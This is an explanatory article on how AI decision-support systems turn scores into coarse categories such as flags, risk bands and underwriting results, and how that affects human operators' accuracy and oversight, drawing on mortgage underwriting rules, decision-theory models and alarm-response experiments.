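# Coarse categorical outputs from AI decision-support systems and their effect on human oversight

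## What is a coarse categorical output, and how is one made from a score?

A coarse categorical output is one of a small, fixed set of messages that a decision-support system shows in place of the number it computed. The operator, the person who makes or confirms the decision, sees a flag, a risk band, a recommendation or a signal to pause. For example, courts use a pretrial risk scale from 1 to 6, and one dental imaging platform marks the risk of disease in three colours.

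In US mortgage lending, for example, a lender that wants to sell a home loan to Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, can enter the application into Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter (DU). DU assesses the risk that the borrower will fall seriously behind on payments and returns a result such as "Approve/Eligible", "Approve/Ineligible" or "Refer with Caution". Other underwriting systems return "Accept", "Refer" or "Ineligible". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, keeps a single list of results for all these systems for reporting purposes. CFPB's *2026 FIG (Filing Instructions Guide)* has 24 numbered results, including "Out of Scope", "Error" and "Unable to Determine".

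Under Fannie Mae's *B3-2-01, General Information on DU* (2021), the lender must decide whether to approve the application, confirm that the data it entered were accurate, and look for facts that would justify departing from DU's recommendation. For example, if the credit report lists a foreclosure that DU failed to detect, the lender must determine whether the loan still meets the guidelines. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2021), Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo compared the recommendations of automated underwriting systems with lenders' decisions and reported that lenders often impose tougher standards than the systems do.

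It is harder for a lender to override a result (decide against the recommendation) in order to favour the borrower. Under Fannie Mae's *B3-2-07* (2019), a lender who gets "Refer with Caution" should check the data and resubmit the file. If the result stands, the lender may still underwrite the loan by hand, where the product allows it, but Fannie Mae will not take it as a DU loan and will not extend its limited waiver of certain promises that lenders make about the loans they sell. An override in this direction therefore means more work and more liability for the lender.

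### Labels, recommended acts and process instructions

People often treat the messages such systems produce as interchangeable. They are not, because they leave different things to the operator.

A label, such as "high risk", describes the case. The operator still has to decide whether the risk is high enough to matter for the decision and what to do about it. With a recommended action, such as "deny", somebody has already combined an estimate of the risk with a view about which mistakes are worse, and the operator only has to accept or override the recommendation. An instruction about the process, such as "pause" or "refer to a second reviewer", determines who looks at the case and when, but leaves the decision itself open.

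A single mortgage underwriting result can combine a risk assessment with a purchasing policy. In Fannie Mae's *B3-2-06, Approve/Ineligible Recommendations* (2023), "Approve" means that the loan meets the company's credit-risk standard, although the word sounds like a recommendation to act. "Ineligible" means that the loan breaks a product rule or falls outside what Fannie Mae currently prefers to buy. The lender has to determine whether the reason for ineligibility also adds credit risk.

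The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), part of the US housing department (HUD), insures mortgages. HUD's page *TOTAL Scorecard* describes a statistical algorithm with two "process classifications". "Accept" means that the FHA will insure the loan without a manual underwriting review, apart from listed exceptions. "Refer" means that a human underwriter must underwrite the loan. HUD forbids lenders to accept or deny a loan solely on the algorithm's assessment, so a lender who treats "Refer" as a denial has misread a label that only determines who reviews the file.

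The absence of a message can also be misread. DU issues "potential red flag" messages, which identify inconsistencies in a file but do not affect the recommendation. Fannie Mae warns lenders that they must ensure the information is accurate whether or not such a message appears.

### From data to category

The path from a case file to a category has three steps, and different people may be responsible for each.

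First, a model turns data into a score. For DU, the data are the loan application and the credit report, and strong factors in a file can offset weak ones. The score need only rank cases, with higher numbers meaning greater risk, so a score of 0.7 does not necessarily mean a 70% chance of the predicted outcome.

The second step, calibration, gives the number that meaning. A score is calibrated when it matches observed frequencies, so that 70% of cases scored 0.7 turn out positive, meaning they have the property the system looks for, such as a later default. Developers check this by grouping past cases by score and counting the outcomes in each group. Where the scores don't match the observed frequencies, they fit a curve that maps one to the other. Calibration is a property of groups. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) points out that the true probabilities of individual cases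 can still vary around the group's average, so a calibrated 0.7 may cover some borrowers with a real risk of 0.5 and others with a real risk of 0.9. An operator who has information about a borrower that the model lacks can sometimes tell them apart.

In the third step, the designer picks thresholds, the scores at which one category ends and the next begins. In the formal version in *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025), K − 1 thresholds divide the range of scores into K intervals, and the system sends the same message for every score within an interval. One threshold separates flagged cases from unflagged ones, and two thresholds create three colour bands. With no thresholds, every case gets the same message and the operator learns nothing from it. If every score has its own message, the system fully discloses the score.

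Coarsening replaces a range of scores with a single message, which discards information. With a threshold of 0.10, cases scored 0.11 and 0.95 produce the same flag. Designers may have good reason to accept this loss, since people often misuse the exact score.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that a system with one fixed threshold needs calibration only at that threshold, because for every other case it matters only whether the score lies above or below it. If positive cases become more common, or one kind of error becomes more serious, the designer needs calibrated scores to know how far to move the threshold, because a ranking alone would leave them guessing.

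### The cost-based threshold

Suppose that a false flag costs F, that a missed case costs M, and that correct decisions cost nothing. Let p be the calibrated probability that the case is positive. Flagging it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of a flag is (1 − p)F. Leaving it unflagged is a mistake with probability p, at an expected cost of pM. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

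(1 − p)F < pM, which rearranges to p > F/(F + M).

The threshold is the score at which flagging and not flagging have the same expected harm. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which many people assume by default. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false flag (F = 1 and M = 9), it is 0.10.

Among 100 cases with a calibrated score of 0.15, about 85 are negative. If a false flag has a loss of 1 and a miss a loss of 9, flagging every case produces 85 false flags and a total loss of 85, while flagging none produces 15 misses and a total loss of 135. Flagging is therefore the correct policy for all of these cases, even though each one is probably negative. An operator who takes "flagged" to mean "probably positive" has misread it, and will come to think a well-designed system is a bad one.

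In this formula, F and M measure how much worse each error is than the correct decision in the same situation. An older convention, which *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) traces to Angstrom in 1922, assigns a cost C to every action taken, needed or not, and a loss L to every miss. Under that convention, the rule is to act when p exceeds C/L. The two rules agree when F = C, because an unnecessary action wastes C, and M = L − C, because a miss incurs L but avoids C. Using L in place of M in the first formula gives the wrong threshold. With C = 1 and L = 2, for example, it gives one third instead of one half.

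The same reasoning can produce a third category, for cases referred to a person. Suppose that a person can review a case at a fixed cost R and is always right. With F = 1 and M = 9, review is better than leaving the case alone when p is above R/9, and better than an automatic flag when p is below 1 − R. At R = 0.45, the system should refer every case with p between 0.05 and 0.55. At R = 0.9 or more, this middle band vanishes. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) proves the general result, assuming that manual review makes no errors. Human reviewers are unlikely to meet that assumption, and their errors make the band narrower.

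Somebody has to choose these numbers, because data can show how often borrowers with a certain profile default but not how many sound applicants a lender should turn away to avoid one default. That choice is then hidden in the threshold. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of kidneys from deceased donors, shows how much the threshold can depend on this choice. The study considers whether to keep a kidney in the allocation sequence or route it out of sequence. It sets the penalty for wrongly keeping a kidney at 1 and gives the penalty for wrongly routing one away seven values from 0.1 to 9. Over that range, the threshold for keeping a kidney in sequence falls from about 0.91 to 0.10. A kidney with a probability of 0.5 stays in sequence under four of the seven values and leaves it under the other three, even though the model and the kidney are the same.

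An operator who sees only the category doesn't see F or M, and may not know whose costs they are. Fannie Mae's guide is fairly clear about this, describing a "Refer with Caution" loan as carrying more risk than is acceptable to Fannie Mae for DU loans. Fannie Mae sets that standard as a buyer of loans, and the lender and the family applying could reasonably weigh the two errors differently without disputing the estimate of risk.

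### Terms for accuracy and response

Imagine 1,000 cases, of which 100 are positive. A system flags 80 of the positive cases and 90 of the 900 negative ones. Its hit rate, the share of positive cases it flags, is 80%. Its false alarm rate, the share of negative cases it flags, is 10%.

The operator knows whether a case was flagged but not whether it is truly positive, and so needs a different measure, the predictive value. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, here 80 of 170, or 47%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged cases that are truly negative, here 810 of 830, or almost 98%. Both change with the proportion of positive cases in the population, even if the hit rate and the false alarm rate stay the same.

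In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) use "compliance" for acting as a flag advises when it appears, and "reliance" for taking no precaution when no flag appears. For example, a nurse complies when she goes to the bedside because an alarm has sounded, and relies on the alarm when she skips her rounds because it hasn't.

Automation bias means giving the system's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, and automation neglect means giving it less. Dreyfuss and Hoong express both with a single exponent on the evidence from the system. If everything else an operator knows leaves the odds even, and the system's score favours "positive" by four to one, the correct probability is 80%. An operator with an exponent of 2 treats the evidence as sixteen to one and arrives at 94%, which is automation bias. An operator with an exponent of one half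 treats it as two to one and arrives at 67%, which is automation neglect.

### Joint accuracy and error detection

Organisations say they keep a person in the decision because person and system together should decide more accurately, and because the person should catch the system's errors. Human oversight here means a person's ability, in practice, to notice and correct those errors before they take effect. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight more broadly, as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system. They also distinguish error detection from synergy, their term for human and system together outperforming either alone, and consider synergy more demanding.

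The goals of accuracy and oversight can conflict. In an experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, 60 students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, and in some blocks of trials a red or green cue appeared first. With the more reliable cues, the students' sensitivity (a measure of how well they told targets from non-targets) rose from about 1 without cues to 2.05 and 2.39 in the two blocks with them. The cue alone would have had a sensitivity of 3.03. A student who obeyed every cue would have been right on roughly 92% of trials, more than the students achieved by adding their own judgment, but would have caught none of the cue's mistakes and so provided no oversight.

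An operator can also catch more errors than another and still make fewer correct decisions. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. An operator who approves everything ends with 900 correct decisions. A second operator reverses 60 of the 100 errors but also reverses 80 correct decisions, and ends with 880. The second operator does worse if all errors are equally serious, but may be well worth having if the 60 errors were the dangerous ones.

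How easily an operator can find an error also depends on where it entered. A lender can find the foreclosure that DU missed, because the lender has the credit report. A badly calibrated score or a badly placed threshold is much harder to find from a single case, because the category looks the same either way and the evidence lies in the outcomes of many cases. With a threshold of 0.10, a flag on a case that proves negative need not be a system error. An operator who clears such a case after finding a new fact has improved on the system, but clearing it because most flagged cases prove negative only replaces the designer's threshold with a higher one. For the 100 cases scored 0.15, that raises the total loss from 85 to 135.

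## How can showing a person less information lead to better decisions?

A category leaves out some of the information in the system's score, and a person who reasons correctly never gains from not having it. The statistician David Blackwell proved the general result in work published in 1953. Someone who sees the score can work out its category and act as if she knew nothing else, so if she chooses well, she will do at least as well on average as someone who sees only the category. She will do better when two scores in the same category call for different decisions.

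The result holds only on average, since accurate information can still mislead in a single case. It also assumes that the person interprets the information correctly, needs no effort to take it in or follow it up, and is rewarded only according to the decision and its outcome, regardless of what the system advised. Real operators violate all of these assumptions, so if coarsening helps, it does so because of human error, effort or incentives.

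### Pooling scores to correct a bias

Dreyfuss and Hoong model the case of human error. A designer controls an AI score for each loan applicant. A loan specialist reads the application, forms her own impression, and then gets a message from the designer before approving or denying the loan. Both want to approve the loans that will be repaid. The designer announces in advance which scores produce which message and keeps to that rule, so nobody is deceived. The model allows the specialist to make almost any error in combining the evidence, as long as better news never makes her more pessimistic.

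For any given impression of the application, there is a lowest score at which a correct reasoner would approve the loan, and a lowest score at which this specialist would. The scores between the two form a disagreement region, where she refuses loans she should approve if she gives the AI too little weight. The designer can show her the same message for these scores and for higher ones at which she would have approved anyway. Because she can't tell which of these scores a loan received, her belief on seeing the message is an average of the beliefs she would have held at each score. If that average is high enough, she approves all the loans.

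Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that full disclosure is best for a specialist who already reasons correctly (a "Bayesian" in these models), which is Blackwell's result in their setting. If she is biased and the designer knows her impression of the application, a binary message with a well-placed threshold always leads to better decisions than full disclosure. If she over-weights the AI, the binary message can lead her to exactly the decisions a correct reasoner would make. Under-weighting is harder to correct. A specialist who nearly ignores the AI may refuse an application even when she gets the favorable message, because that message covers every case above the threshold, weak and strong. The designer then has to raise the threshold until the favorable message is strong enough to change her decision, and she refuses some weaker applications that a correct reasoner would approve.

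A designer rarely knows what the specialist thinks of a particular application. For this situation, Dreyfuss and Hoong propose setting the threshold at the "AI-only boundary", the score above which someone who knew only the score would approve. If the scores are calibrated, this is the cost-based threshold described earlier. Moving the threshold changes the recommendation for cases near it and also changes which specialists follow the recommendation. If it has little effect on who follows, and those who do have impressions much like everyone else's, the best threshold is close to the AI-only boundary.

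A designer can use this result to decide where to put a single threshold. The result does not show that a single threshold leads to better decisions than the score when the designer cannot see the specialist's impression. Dreyfuss and Hoong treat that as an empirical question.

The approximation can also be poor. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) gives an example in which a judge and a system each have one number between 0 and 1, drawn independently. Releasing the defendant goes badly exactly when the two numbers add up to 1 or more. Suppose a needless detention carries a loss of 1 and a bad release a loss of 9. A system acting alone should detain when its number is above 0.1. But if the system instead tells a judge who reasons correctly whether its number is above a single threshold, the most useful threshold is 0.5 whatever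 the losses are, because she weighs the losses herself and needs the message only for its information. The paper's formulas imply an expected loss of 0.45 with no message, 0.37 with the threshold at 0.1, and 0.23 with the threshold at 0.5. Showing her the system's number would reduce the loss to zero. Dreyfuss and Hoong's condition fails here because the set of cases in which the judge follows the message changes quickly as the threshold moves.

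### Two reviewers and one message

A small example shows how pooling AI scores into one category can improve or worsen decisions. Before seeing any evidence, a reviewer knows that an applicant is as likely to repay as not. Wrong approvals and wrong rejections are equally bad, so she should approve when the chance of repayment is above one half. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that evidence is for an applicant who will repay than for one who won't. The AI score has a ratio of either 3 or 9. Under full disclosure the reviewer sees which ratio applies, while under coarsening she sees the same "approve" message for both and treats the two as equally likely.

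Reviewer A has somewhat discouraging evidence of her own, with a ratio of 0.5. She underweights the AI by taking the square root of its ratio. Reviewer B has more discouraging evidence, with a ratio of 0.25, and weighs everything correctly.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of repayment when the AI ratio is 3 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Reviewer's belief when she sees the ratio of 3 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
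| Reviewer's belief when she sees the ratio of 9 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Reviewer's belief on the pooled message | 0.53 | 0.56 |

At a ratio of 3, A should multiply the prior odds of 0.5 by 3 to get odds of 1.5, a 60% chance of repayment. She multiplies by 1.73 instead, gets 46%, and wrongly refuses the loan. With the pooled message, her belief is the average of 46% and 60%, which is 53%, so she correctly approves it.

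B multiplies 0.25 by 3, gets 43%, and rightly refuses. On the pooled message she averages 0.43 and 0.69 and approves. She has made no mistake in reasoning, since 56% is the correct belief for someone who knows only that the score was one of the two. But every time the score was in fact 3, she approves a loan that the full evidence told against. (A reviewer with discouraging evidence should expect the lower score a little more often than the higher one. Allowing for this lowers both pooled beliefs slightly and leaves both above one half.)

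When the ratio is 3, pooling raises A's chance of a correct decision from 40% to 60% and lowers B's from 57% to 43%. Pooling therefore improves overall accuracy if more than about 42% of such cases are like A's. A designer who doesn't know this share can't tell from the model alone whether to pool.

An AI ratio of 3 on its own implies a 75% chance of repayment, so the AI favours approval in both cases. Pooling leads A to follow a recommendation that was right, but it also stops B from overriding one that her own evidence showed to be wrong. Human oversight is meant to catch such cases. With the score, B could see that the AI's support for approval was weak enough for her evidence to outweigh it.

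Coarsening has another drawback at the opposite end of the scale. A reviewer with very discouraging evidence may refuse regardless of the binary message, even though a score near certainty would have changed her mind. If the designer pools that score with moderate ones, the reviewer can't tell them apart, so the high score no longer persuades her.

### Accuracy at each disclosed probability

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) proposes measuring V(x), the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after learning from a calibrated AI that the chance of a positive is x. People's knowledge, biases and effort all affect V, but the designer needs only the resulting curve and doesn't have to model the bias.

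The shape of the curve determines whether pooling helps. Suppose scores of 0.5 and 0.9 are equally common, and people are right 65% of the time when they see the first and 85% when they see the second. With full disclosure, average accuracy is 75%. If both scores are pooled into one message, people learn only that the chance is 0.7, and accuracy becomes V(0.7). If V(0.7) is 70%, pooling lowers accuracy by five points, and if it is 80%, pooling raises accuracy by five. A curve is convex if, between any two of its points, it never rises above the straight line joining them. If V is convex, pooling can never raise accuracy, so full disclosure is the best way to inform people.

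If a person reasons correctly and has a fixed amount of evidence of her own that is independent of the AI's, V has to be convex, because otherwise she could gain by ignoring information (Blackwell's result). But V can also be convex when people reason incorrectly. In their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that people gave the AI too little weight and that V was still roughly convex. A bias therefore justifies coarsening only if it makes V non-convex, for instance by making people discount the AI more heavily at extreme scores than at moderate ones. In that case, the designer should pool the extremes.

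Agarwal and colleagues also consider who should decide, separately from what to show. A person who always followed the AI would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Where the person's actual accuracy, V(x), is lower than that, their involvement makes the system worse, and Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the designer should automate those cases if the rules allow it.

The method used by Agarwal and colleagues assumes that people do equally well whether they learn that the AI's score is 0.7 or that it is either 0.5 or 0.9 with equal chances, because the average is the same. Dreyfuss and Hoong reject this assumption, which generally fails when the person and the AI draw on the same evidence. Agarwal and colleagues themselves give an extreme case, in which the person's own judgment always matches the AI's score. If the AI reports 0.5, her own judgment is also 0.5, and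 she is right half the time. If the AI instead reports that the score is either 0 or 1 with equal chances, the average is still 0.5, but she knows from her own judgment which it is and is always right.

In their experiment, the correlation between human and AI assessments was fairly low (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones), and the accuracy they predicted from V was within 1.6 points of what they later observed. In an experiment that Dreyfuss and Hoong ran with loan specialists, by contrast, the human's impression added nothing to the AI score. Each approach may therefore be right for the setting it was built for, and a designer should first find out how much information the operator has that the system lacks.

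### When the operator already has the same evidence

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies this overlap. It defines the benefit of AI assistance as the value its new information would have for a perfect reasoner, minus the loss from the person's misuse of the assistance. Assistance makes decisions worse when the loss is larger than the value.

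The paper studies a misuse of information called correlation neglect, which means treating two overlapping pieces of evidence as independent. In its example, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases, with a false alarm rate of 1%. One positive finding raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, while two independent positive findings raise it to 83.1%. But if the AI's flag only repeats what the doctor saw in the same X-ray, the chance after both is still 6.5%, and a doctor who treats them as independent will wrongly put it at 83.1%.

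In the paper's main model, overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. When overlap is below one half, the AI helps even a person who double-counts the shared evidence. When it is above one half, a weak AI makes her estimates less accurate. For example, suppose the overlap is 75%, her own evidence is as informative as her prior knowledge, and the AI is half as informative as her own evidence. The model's formulas give an expected squared error of 0.50 without the AI. Seeing the AI's output lowers a perfect reasoner's error to 0.49 but raises the double-counter's to 0.52. The AI would help the double-counter only if it were more informative than her own evidence.

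Withholding the AI's output entirely, the extreme form of coarsening, helps in this model, but it also discards the quarter of the AI's evidence that was new to her. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss, or designing interfaces that separate new information from old. Either would address the double-counting while losing less of the new evidence.

### When the message changes how hard people look

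A confident score can lead people to stop investigating, an effect Agarwal and colleagues call effort crowd-out. If this effect is strong enough, it makes V non-convex even for a person who reasons perfectly.

Suppose a fact-checker can look up a source that gives the right answer 80% of the time. Because this takes effort, she does it only when it would raise her chance of being right by more than 20 percentage points. If the AI reports a 30% or 70% chance that a statement is true, following it is right 70% of the time. Looking up the source would add only 10 points, so she follows the AI. Now suppose the two scores are equally common and the system sends the same message for both. She then knows only that each statement has an even chance of being true. Guessing would be right half the time, so she looks up every statement and gets 80% right.

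Blackwell's result still holds for the checker herself. After subtracting her effort, she ends with 0.6 under the vague message and 0.7 under full disclosure. The organisation gains from the vague message because it counts correct answers and she does the work of finding them. Coarsening also improves oversight here, since the vague message gives her a reason to examine cases she would otherwise have accepted without checking. Agarwal and colleagues found crowd-out among their fact-checkers, but it was too weak to overturn the case for full disclosure.

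How common such cases are depends partly on how much effort it takes to investigate. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model a person who reasons correctly and chooses how much to investigate after receiving advice. They assume that the effort required depends on how much uncertainty the investigation removes. When there are only two possible states of the world, such as "will repay" and "won't repay", they prove that AI advice never lowers the average quality of the final decision. The theorem doesn't cover the fact-checker above, because her look-up takes the same effort however uncertain she is to begin with. Opening a file or ordering a test often takes a fixed amount of time or money too, so the theorem offers limited reassurance.

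With three states, the guarantee fails even under their own assumption. In one of their examples, a patient has a mild condition with probability 0.3, a condition that makes treatment harmful with probability 0.6, and a severe condition with probability 0.1. Treatment is worth 1, −3 and 3 respectively, and no treatment is worth 0. Without AI, the clinician runs tests before deciding, and her decisions are worth 0.364 on average. Then she gets an AI flag that identifies the severe condition perfectly. She treats every flagged patient, but for the others the chance of harm is now two in three, so she neither tests nor treats them. Mildly ill patients who would have benefited from treatment therefore go without it, and the average value of her decisions falls to 0.300, a loss of almost 18%.

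The clinician is better off with the flag once her saved effort is counted, so she has no reason to complain about it. Chen and colleagues therefore advise organisations to check whether coarse recommendations and confidence flags suppress follow-up tests, record reviews or verification. An organisation that checked only its flags' accuracy would miss this problem. The fact-checker needed a vaguer message to make her look, but the clinician would make better decisions with a more detailed one. A system that named all three conditions would raise the value of her decisions to 0.6.

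### When overriding is risky for the operator

People may also follow a recommendation they believe is wrong, because they suffer more for an error made against advice than for the same error made with it. A judge who releases a defendant against a "detain" recommendation may face public anger if the defendant reoffends. McLaughlin and Spiess model this as an extra personal loss for mistakes that go against the recommendation. They attribute the extra loss either to institutional audits and backlash or to psychology, because people feel a loss more keenly when they measure it against what the system advised.

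Suppose a needless detention and a bad release each count as a loss of 1. A judge who cares only about the outcome detains when the chance of a bad outcome from release is above one half. Now suppose she also faces a personal penalty of 2 for a bad release against the system's advice. When the system recommends detention, her threshold falls to 1/(1 + 1 + 2), or one quarter. If she puts the risk at 40% after taking the recommendation into account, she detains even though she believes release is right.

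As the penalty grows, she follows the advice more often, and in the limit she departs from it only when she is certain it is wrong. Her own evidence then hardly affects the decisions, and McLaughlin and Spiess show that a recommendation can lead to worse outcomes than no recommendation. If a judge alone would be right 85% of the time, and fear makes her obey a system that is right 75% of the time, the advice lowers her accuracy by ten percentage points. She also becomes a weaker check on the system, since she will correct only its most obvious errors.

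When people follow one recommendation too readily, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest issuing it less often. They prove that this is the right adjustment when the penalty is small and certain regularity conditions hold. They also propose a neutral "don't know" output for when the system is unsure. This output still conveys that the risk is intermediate but gives the judge no advice to defy, so she can use her own evidence freely. The same reasoning can justify withholding a borderline risk score, since a doctor may read a high score as an instruction to test.

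These remedies leave the penalty in place. If an audit or liability rule creates the penalty, the organisation could change that rule instead and keep the information. Fannie Mae's lenders, for example, take on more liability when they underwrite a "Refer with Caution" loan by hand. They would probably weigh such cases differently without the added liability.

Coarser output can also make people more willing to share information. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (2026) describes a firm that wants its workers to reveal their private preferences. In some conditions, workers who learned the exact state of affairs from the AI would be worse off if they revealed those preferences. If the AI instead gives the same output for a small range of states, workers still benefit from revealing them, and what the firm learns can outweigh the lost precision.

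### Whether the operator understands the rule

A coarse message has the effect these models predict only if its reader knows which cases produce it. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) examines this condition for systems that show a few facts about a case instead of a score. A "sophisticated" reader considers why the system chose those facts, while a "naive" reader takes them at face value and fills in the rest from general knowledge. A selection rule designed for sophisticated readers can perform arbitrarily badly with naive ones, so Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers.

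In a simulation based on about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area, highlighting ten features chosen for each home produced smaller errors than showing all 43 available. The simulation used mathematical models in place of human readers, so the result shows that less information can reduce errors but not how large the effect would be with people.

Silence raises the same difficulty. When a system shows nothing because its own score is uncertain, the silence reveals that uncertainty to an operator who knows the rule, while one who doesn't may take it for an all-clear. In *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) avoid this by basing the choice on facts the operator can already see, so that silence reveals nothing about what the AI predicted. For each case, their method estimates the operator's chance of error with and without the AI's information,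 and shows the information only when it should reduce error by enough to justify showing it. The method depends on good estimates of how people err. Giacchetta and colleagues prove that with poor estimates it can do worse than never showing the information, though only by a bounded amount.

### When the aim is to make people follow the system

Agarwal and colleagues' method works for goals besides accuracy. When they replaced V with the probability that a person takes the action the AI favours, the best design for their fact-checkers changed from full disclosure to a binary signal.

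A binary signal could make people agree with the system more often. If both kinds of error are equally bad, scores of 0.55 and 0.95 favour the same action, but people will feel much freer to depart from the first. If one message covers both scores, and they are equally common, it implies a probability of 0.75, which may be enough to make people comply in every case. The extra agreement then comes mostly from cases near the threshold, where the system is most often wrong (45% of the time at a score of 0.55).

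More agreement improves decisions when the operator knows nothing that the system doesn't, because every override of a sound recommendation is then a mistake. Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan experiment is an example. But as Agarwal and colleagues point out, automation would beat any form of collaboration there if the rules allowed it. The theoretical case for a binary message is therefore clearest where a human check can contribute least. When operators have evidence of their own, as Reviewer B does, a format that increases agreement may do so by suppressing the corrections that the organisation employs them to make.

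V distinguishes these situations better than a rising rate of agreement, which can't separate them. If people who see a score of 0.55 are right 70% of the time, they are doing 15 percentage points better than if they always followed the system, and an organisation that hides the score could lose that gain. If they are right 50% of the time, the score isn't helping them, and showing a category instead might.

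## How do operators respond to flags, and to their absence?

When the thing a system looks for is rare, most of its flags are false, even if the system is fairly accurate. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 cases are positive, and the system flags 90 of them but also falsely flags 990 (10%) of the other 9,900. Only 90 of its 1,080 flags are true, a positive predictive value of 8.3%. Ten of the 8,920 unflagged cases are positive.

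This system classifies 90% of cases correctly, but an operator who checks its flags finds eleven false ones for every true one. To make half of the flags true without losing the 90 hits, the developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 10% to about 0.9%. Getty, Swets and colleagues note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995) that warnings often have a low predictive value even when they come from very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds.

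### Why ignoring most flags can be reasonable

Suppose first that the operator has no way to check a flag. She will act needlessly 990 times if she acts on every flag and miss 90 positive cases if she ignores them all, so acting is better only if a miss is more than eleven times as bad as a needless action. An operator who ignores the flags may weigh the two errors differently from the designer, or count something the designer left out, such as her time.

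If she can check the flags, and each check takes ten minutes, she will spend 180 hours on them, or two hours for each positive case she finds. That time is well spent if the positive cases are cancers, but not if they are minor clerical errors.

The ten missed cases are much harder to find. Only one unflagged case in 892 is positive, so at the same ten minutes per file she would spend about 149 hours on each one she found. If she picked 100 unflagged files at random, she would find nothing 89% of the time. Ordinary casework will therefore lead her to believe that unflagged files are safe. An organisation that wants to know about its misses has to audit unflagged files.

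A missing flag lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.1%, but the operator's own evidence can raise it again. Suppose that in an unflagged file she notices a warning sign that is fifty times as common among positive cases as among negative ones, and that is unrelated to anything the system measured. The case then has about a 5% chance of being positive, not far below the 8.3% for a flagged case. She will still close the file if she takes the missing flag as clearance.

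### Alarms that operators cannot check

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to answer alarms slowly, or not at all, after many false ones. Getty and colleagues measured response times and found that participants mostly answered quickly when at least 39% of warnings were true, but were clearly slower when only 25% were.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied whether people respond to alarms at all. They ran four experiments in Berlin with 256 students, who operated a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system inspected containers of the finished product and showed a red light for a suspected fault and a green light otherwise. The students decided whether to rework each container or let it pass, while doing mental arithmetic for another task. The researchers divided them into five groups and varied how many containers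 were faulty, so that alarms were right 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. In all five groups, the system flagged 80% of faulty containers and 40% of sound ones. Students earned two points for a correct decision and lost two for either kind of error.

In the first experiment, 56 students could not check whether an alarm was valid. By the second block of 100 containers, the group whose alarms were valid 10% of the time answered about 16% of them, while the 70% and 90% groups answered nearly all of theirs. Of the 35 students whose alarms were valid half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly every one.

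When only 10% or 30% of the alarms were true, the best way to earn points was to ignore them all. Students who answered only some did worse. In the 30% group, these students answered 47% of their alarms on average. Since they had no way to tell which alarms were true, they could expect to be right about 51% of the time, compared with 70% if they had ignored every alarm. Manzey and colleagues suggest that they may have been reluctant to stay passive when a red light was on.

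Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (2010), tested whether distrust explained the unanswered alarms, very probably on the same 56 students, since the number, sexes and mean age all match. The students' response rates correlated at 0.65 with their own estimates of how often alarms were true, and their trust ratings added nothing to the prediction. Trust was lowest in the group whose alarms were right half the time and somewhat higher in the group whose alarms were nearly always false, apparently because the students were rating how predictable the alarms were. An organisation that responds to ignored flags by trying to build trust may therefore be addressing the wrong cause.

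### What changes when operators can check

In the second Berlin experiment, 80 students could open a display that showed for certain whether the container was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't work on the arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, the students checked most of them, and no student ignored 90% or more of them.

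Students whose alarms were right only 10% of the time made correct decisions on 98% of them, while students whose alarms were right 90% of the time made correct decisions on 87%. The students with the more accurate alarms checked them less often. They acted on most without checking, and so reworked containers that a check would have shown to be sound. Their decisions were slightly worse than if they had obeyed every alarm.

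The students were also far more cautious about ignoring alarms than about obeying them, even when the risk of error was the same. Ignoring an alarm that is right 10% of the time is as likely to be a mistake as obeying one that is right 90% of the time, and the scoring penalised both mistakes equally. The students may have feared misses more than needless work, perhaps because the scenario was set in a chemical plant. Manzey and colleagues also suggest that people may tolerate an error more easily if they made it by following the system. McLaughlin and Spiess assume something similar about their judge.

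All this checking reduced the number of arithmetic orders students completed. Students in the three groups with the least valid alarms completed about 61, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

The third experiment lengthened each check to about 14 seconds, and its 60 students checked only a little less. In the fourth, another 60 students had the shorter check but also a third task. Those with 10% valid alarms now ignored most of them, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. Checking remained the most common response when 30% or 50% of alarms were valid. A heavier overall workload thus did more to bring back the cry-wolf effect than a longer check did. Organisations that add a review step to a full caseload may face the same problem, which is similar to what hospital staff call alert fatigue.

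### Silence as clearance

The opposite of the cry-wolf effect is treating the absence of a flag as proof that a case is safe. In the first Berlin experiment, in the groups whose green lights were right at least 86% of the time, every student let nearly all green-lit containers pass, but they had no way to check the containers and so no better option.

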